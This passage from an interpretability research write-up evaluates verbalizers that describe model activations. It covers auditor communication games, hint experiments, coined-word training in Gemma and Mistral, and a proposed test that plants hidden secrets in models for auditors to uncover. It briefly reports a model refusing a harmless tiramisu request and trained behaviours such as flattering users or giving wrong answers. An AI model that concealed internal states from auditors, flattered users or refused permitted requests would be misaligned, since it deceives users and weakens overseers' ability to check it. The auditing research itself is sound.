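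Two descriptions can also make the same predictions on most inputs, so the useful inputs are those where they disagree. For example, the NLA's descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 represented the writer of an English prompt as a Russian speaker even before the word "vodka". To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. If "vodka" had been the only cause, it should have answered in English. The researchers also used the descriptions to find faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. This supports the general account, though not every claim in the descriptions.

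Editing is useful for long descriptions because researchers can change one clause without naming the whole state. But the rhyme experiment, where "rabbit" became "mouse", showed how hard it is to tell a changed plan from a promoted word. Researchers can also change the state and check whether the description changes too, as they did when they steered test awareness.

Using a description to pick from a set of candidates gives a score with a known chance level, but somebody has to know which candidate is true. The candidates also need to be similar, because if only one is about cooking, a description as vague as "something to do with food" is enough to pick it.

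### NLAs as speakers in a communication game

Denamganaï's October 2026 study treats this last test as a game in which a speaker sees something and sends a message, and a listener acts on that message. An NLA's verbalizer is a speaker that trains with one listener, the reconstructor, and that training doesn't reward messages for ruling out alternatives. An auditor is a different listener, who has to decide which of several accounts of the model is true.

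In the auditor's game, the listener was a language model that had to pick the true account of a chat from a list that also contained altered versions. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the accounts from about 100 real chats. Each account covered one aspect of a chat, such as the topic or what the user asked for, and a false version might change "trademark" to "copyright". The verbalizer never saw the accounts, so it couldn't tailor its description to them.

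The score is the share of false accounts that rank below the true one, which is 50% by chance. But the false versions can give themselves away, for instance if they all differ from the true account at the same point. This is why Denamganaï measured gains from the listener's score with a description of the wrong chat. For Qwen's NLA, that score was 56.3%, compared with 61.5% for the right description, so the gain was:

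$$\frac{61.5-56.3}{100-56.3}\approx 12\%$$

An easier version of the game used true accounts of other chats as the false options. The table shows the gain in both versions.

| What the listener reads | Accounts of other chats | Altered accounts of the same chat |
|---|---|---|
| NLA, Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 12% |
| NLA, Gemma 3 12B | 77% | 26% |
| Activation Oracle, Gemma, at the NLA's layer | 60% | 19% |
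| Activation Oracle, Gemma, at its usual layer | 47% | 8% |
| Logit lens, Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 2% |
| Logit lens, Gemma 3 12B | 21% | 7% |
| The transcript itself, Qwen2.5-7B | 95% | 99.7% |

The NLA descriptions usually identified the chat but did little to distinguish a true account from a close alternative. A test with unrelated candidates would have made them look much better than they are. The Activation Oracle again received only a general request, so its scores may understate what it can do.

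Wording can also inflate the score. Denamganaï built another listener that used the NLA's own reconstructor to compare each account with the description. It gained about 18% on Qwen's chats, but only 2% after a paraphrase replaced the true account, so most of its gain had come from the wording of that account. The language model listener kept its 12% gain after the same change.

### Content beyond the transcript

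The transcript determines every account in these games. Denamganaï proves that, in such cases, a description can't contain more information than the transcript, although it might make the information easier to use. The activation also adds no information for someone who knows exactly how the model's weights work, because they could compute it from the text. Real auditors don't know this, so they can learn from an activation about a plan or a fine-tuned habit that the transcript doesn't show.

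Denamganaï's hint experiment concerned one such fact. In some cases, the model switched from B to D when the prompt mentioned that a professor favored D. In matching controls, the professor favored B, which the model would have chosen anyway. The two kinds of transcript looked alike, and the listener had to choose between "the hint drove the answer" and "the answer is the model's own".

A listener that knew the subject could also score 82% on one set of questions in this test without any information about the model. This was possible because the hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, while the control hints often pointed to the right one. Denamganaï removed this advantage by separately scoring the cases where every hint was wrong.

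The NLA descriptions gave a gain of at most 8% on those cases, and the logit lens and the Activation Oracle gave at most 5%. A probe on the same activations had an AUC of 0.84 for Qwen on one such set, but that set had only 14 questions. NLA descriptions of the hint's last token echoed the hint whether or not it changed the answer, so they did not show whether the hint had any effect.

Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether the description was true in this case, but no equally simple rerun shows what a model intends, so we can't infer from this result how well verbalizers report intentions.

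### Counting only what the description adds

Denamganaï's listeners received either the transcript or a description. To measure what a description adds to the transcript, researchers should compare readers who have only the transcript with readers who have both.

Suppose a reader has to pick the right state from eight candidates, so chance is 12.5%. Readers who see only the transcript are right 50% of the time, and readers who also see the verbalizer's description are right 70% of the time. Only the 20-point gain can be credited to the description, because the transcript alone accounts for the other 37.5 points above chance.

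Some of the 20 points may still come from the text, because the verbalizer might be better than the reader at interpreting it. Researchers can check this by having the verbalizer's base model write a description from the transcript alone. If a reader with that description gets 65%, only 5 of the 20 points can be attributed to the activation. The sample also has to be large enough, since with 100 separate questions for each reader, the margin of error on the 20-point gain would be about 13 points.

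### Coining words for a model's concepts

If a concept has no name, researchers could give it one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and models divide up the world differently and need new shared words. They also expect new words to make researchers less likely to assume that a model's concept matches a human one, as they tend to do when they label a direction "sentiment".

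In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained such words into Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They added a token to the vocabulary and trained the model on requests that used it, like "Give me a ___ answer", paired with responses that showed the intended behavior. Training changed only the new token's input vector, so the model behaved as before whenever the word was absent.

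They then asked the model a dozen questions about what the word meant and had a stronger model summarize the replies. To test the summary, they replaced the coined word in the prompt with it and measured whether it produced the same behavior. They call this plug-in evaluation. In the table, 0% is the model's usual behavior and 100% is the behavior in the training examples.

| Behavior | Coined word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
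|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flatter the user | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Give wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Use "like" very often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average over seven behaviors | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions kept most of the effect, while even the best single words lost more than half of it on average. This supports the idea that something hard to express in one word can still have a good description. But all seven behaviors are easy to name in ordinary English.

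A description can also pass the plug-in test even though it would mislead a person. The model gave "lack" as one synonym for the one-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, because it works on models but people would see it as unrelated.

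The 127% for wrong answers has a similar problem. That description is a request for random words, cut-off sentences and misspellings. Following it will certainly produce wrong answers, but it poorly describes what a wrong answer is. The test scores only the behavior researchers chose to measure, so it can't detect other errors in a description.

One experiment tested a concept that people would struggle to recognize, namely responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference answer. With a coined word for this concept, 67% of Gemma's responses met the criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A coined word can therefore let people control a property they may not understand.

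Models are less reliable at writing coined words. In the Gemma experiments, the model could read the new words but not write them. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) allowed Mistral 7B to write them, and taught it "~kidmode" for answers suited to young children. The model handled modifiers sensibly, giving more technical answers for "not ~kidmode" and the most technical for "anti-~kidmode". But when asked to describe such answers, it sometimes made up words such as "Poornessily". Park and colleagues suspect these were failed attempts at "~kidmode", which had appeared only in prompts during training.

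There is less evidence about whether people can learn a model's concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite work by Schut and colleagues, who found new concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that experts can learn a concept that first appeared in a machine, but not that coined words help. The language model experiments measured what models did with the coined words, not what people learned from them.

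### A label or a description?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim distinguish referring to a concept from understanding it. They trained one word on responses that Gemma had rated highly. When they asked for "extremely" good responses in the word's sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, the model refused. The word explained nothing by itself, but the researchers could learn from it by combining it with ordinary words and looking at the results.

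They also consider the objection that a longer description in existing words would be enough. They accept that one may be possible for any concept, but think it would be too cumbersome, like having to explain what a house is every time you mention one. Convenience is a good reason to coin words, but if a concept can't be described in existing words, a new word gives people only a label for it.

Coining a word for a state doesn't automatically make the state token-aligned. In the Gemma experiments, the new token had an input vector but the model couldn't output it, so a lens that scores output tokens would still have no entry for the concept. Researchers could add a row for the token to the output matrix, but that row would act much like a named probe.

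A practical way to test a word for the state is to teach it to people through examples, then ask them which new inputs will produce the state and what the model will do. If they answer well and can explain their answers to someone who hasn't seen the examples, the state has become verbalizable. The word is still only a label if all they can do is type it into a prompt to get the behavior.

### A planted test of token alignment

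None of these tests separates the effect of token alignment from the effects of other differences between secrets. The proposed design below combines parts of existing studies to do this. It would plant five kinds of secret in copies of one base model. Each kind would have eight possible values, so random guessing would always be correct 12.5% of the time.

| Form of secret | Example with eight possible values | Existing work to build on |
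|---|---|---|
| Word | Which of eight nouns the model is hiding | Taboo models |
| Relation | Which of eight pairings of boss and employee holds | Dawlah and colleagues' sentences about who acts on whom |
| Rule | Which of eight rules decides a loan application | *Pando* |
| Layout | Which of eight patterns of squares is blocked on a grid | Lee and colleagues' edits to Othello boards |
| Graded preference | Which of eight weightings of price against location guides a choice | *Self-Interpretability* |

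*Self-Interpretability* (2025) shows how to train a known quantity into a model and check that the model learned it. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to give chosen weights to the attributes of the options in a decision. The weights estimated from the models' decisions correlated with the chosen weights at 0.84 and 0.87. The models' reports of their weights were also meaningfully correlated with the weights they used, while reports from models without this training were almost uncorrelated with those weights.

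The test would have five steps:

1. **Train the secrets to the same behavioral strength.** For example, each secret should determine the model's choice in about 90% of new cases where it is relevant. The training data should also include plenty of unrelated chat, since Taboo secrets were unusually easy to read without it.
2. **Vary alignment within each form.** Some words should be single tokens and others several. Some relations should have a common name, such as "boss", and others only a longer description. Otherwise, a difference between words and layouts could come from length or binding.
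3. **Measure alignment before verbalizing.** Researchers could take the average difference between activations from models with different secrets and calculate how much of it a few J-lens directions explain. Fixing this number first prevents them from calling a secret "non-verbal" because the verbalizer missed it.
4. **Fit a probe and test it on new copies.** Bersia and Gaintseva's probes may have recognized particular fine-tuned copies, so the test copies should come from separate training runs.
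5. **Compare readers.** One gets the transcript, one gets the transcript and the description, and one gets the transcript and a description from a model with a different secret. All three choose among the eight values and predict the model's decisions on new cases.

The transcript should be the same for all eight values of a secret, as the user's messages were when Torrielli and colleagues compared Taboo models. The transcript-only reader should then score about 12.5%, and a higher score would show that the secret had leaked into the text. Denamganaï suggests steering the model without changing the text, which is an easier way to get different states from one transcript. Researchers would then have to confirm separately that the steering produced the intended state.

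If the verbalizer's gain falls as token alignment falls while the probe's accuracy stays the same, alignment is probably what matters. If the gain depends on the form but not on alignment within it, the difficulty more likely comes from binding, length or a lack of suitable training. If the probe fails too, the information may not be in the activation, and we can learn little from the verbalizer's failure.

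Matching behavior doesn't guarantee that the secrets are equally strong inside the model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues' "activation shift" compares how far fine-tuning moves an activation with how much activations normally vary. Researchers could use it to check whether the five forms produce similar shifts at the layer the verbalizer reads.

The test would also need to be large. Suppose a verbalizer raised accuracy in predicting yes-or-no decisions from 50% to 54%, a gain about as large as the best ones in *Pando*. Detecting that gain with 80% probability would take roughly 2,400 separate questions for each reader. It would take more if answers about the same model tended to be right or wrong together, so the researchers would need many trained models as well as many questions.
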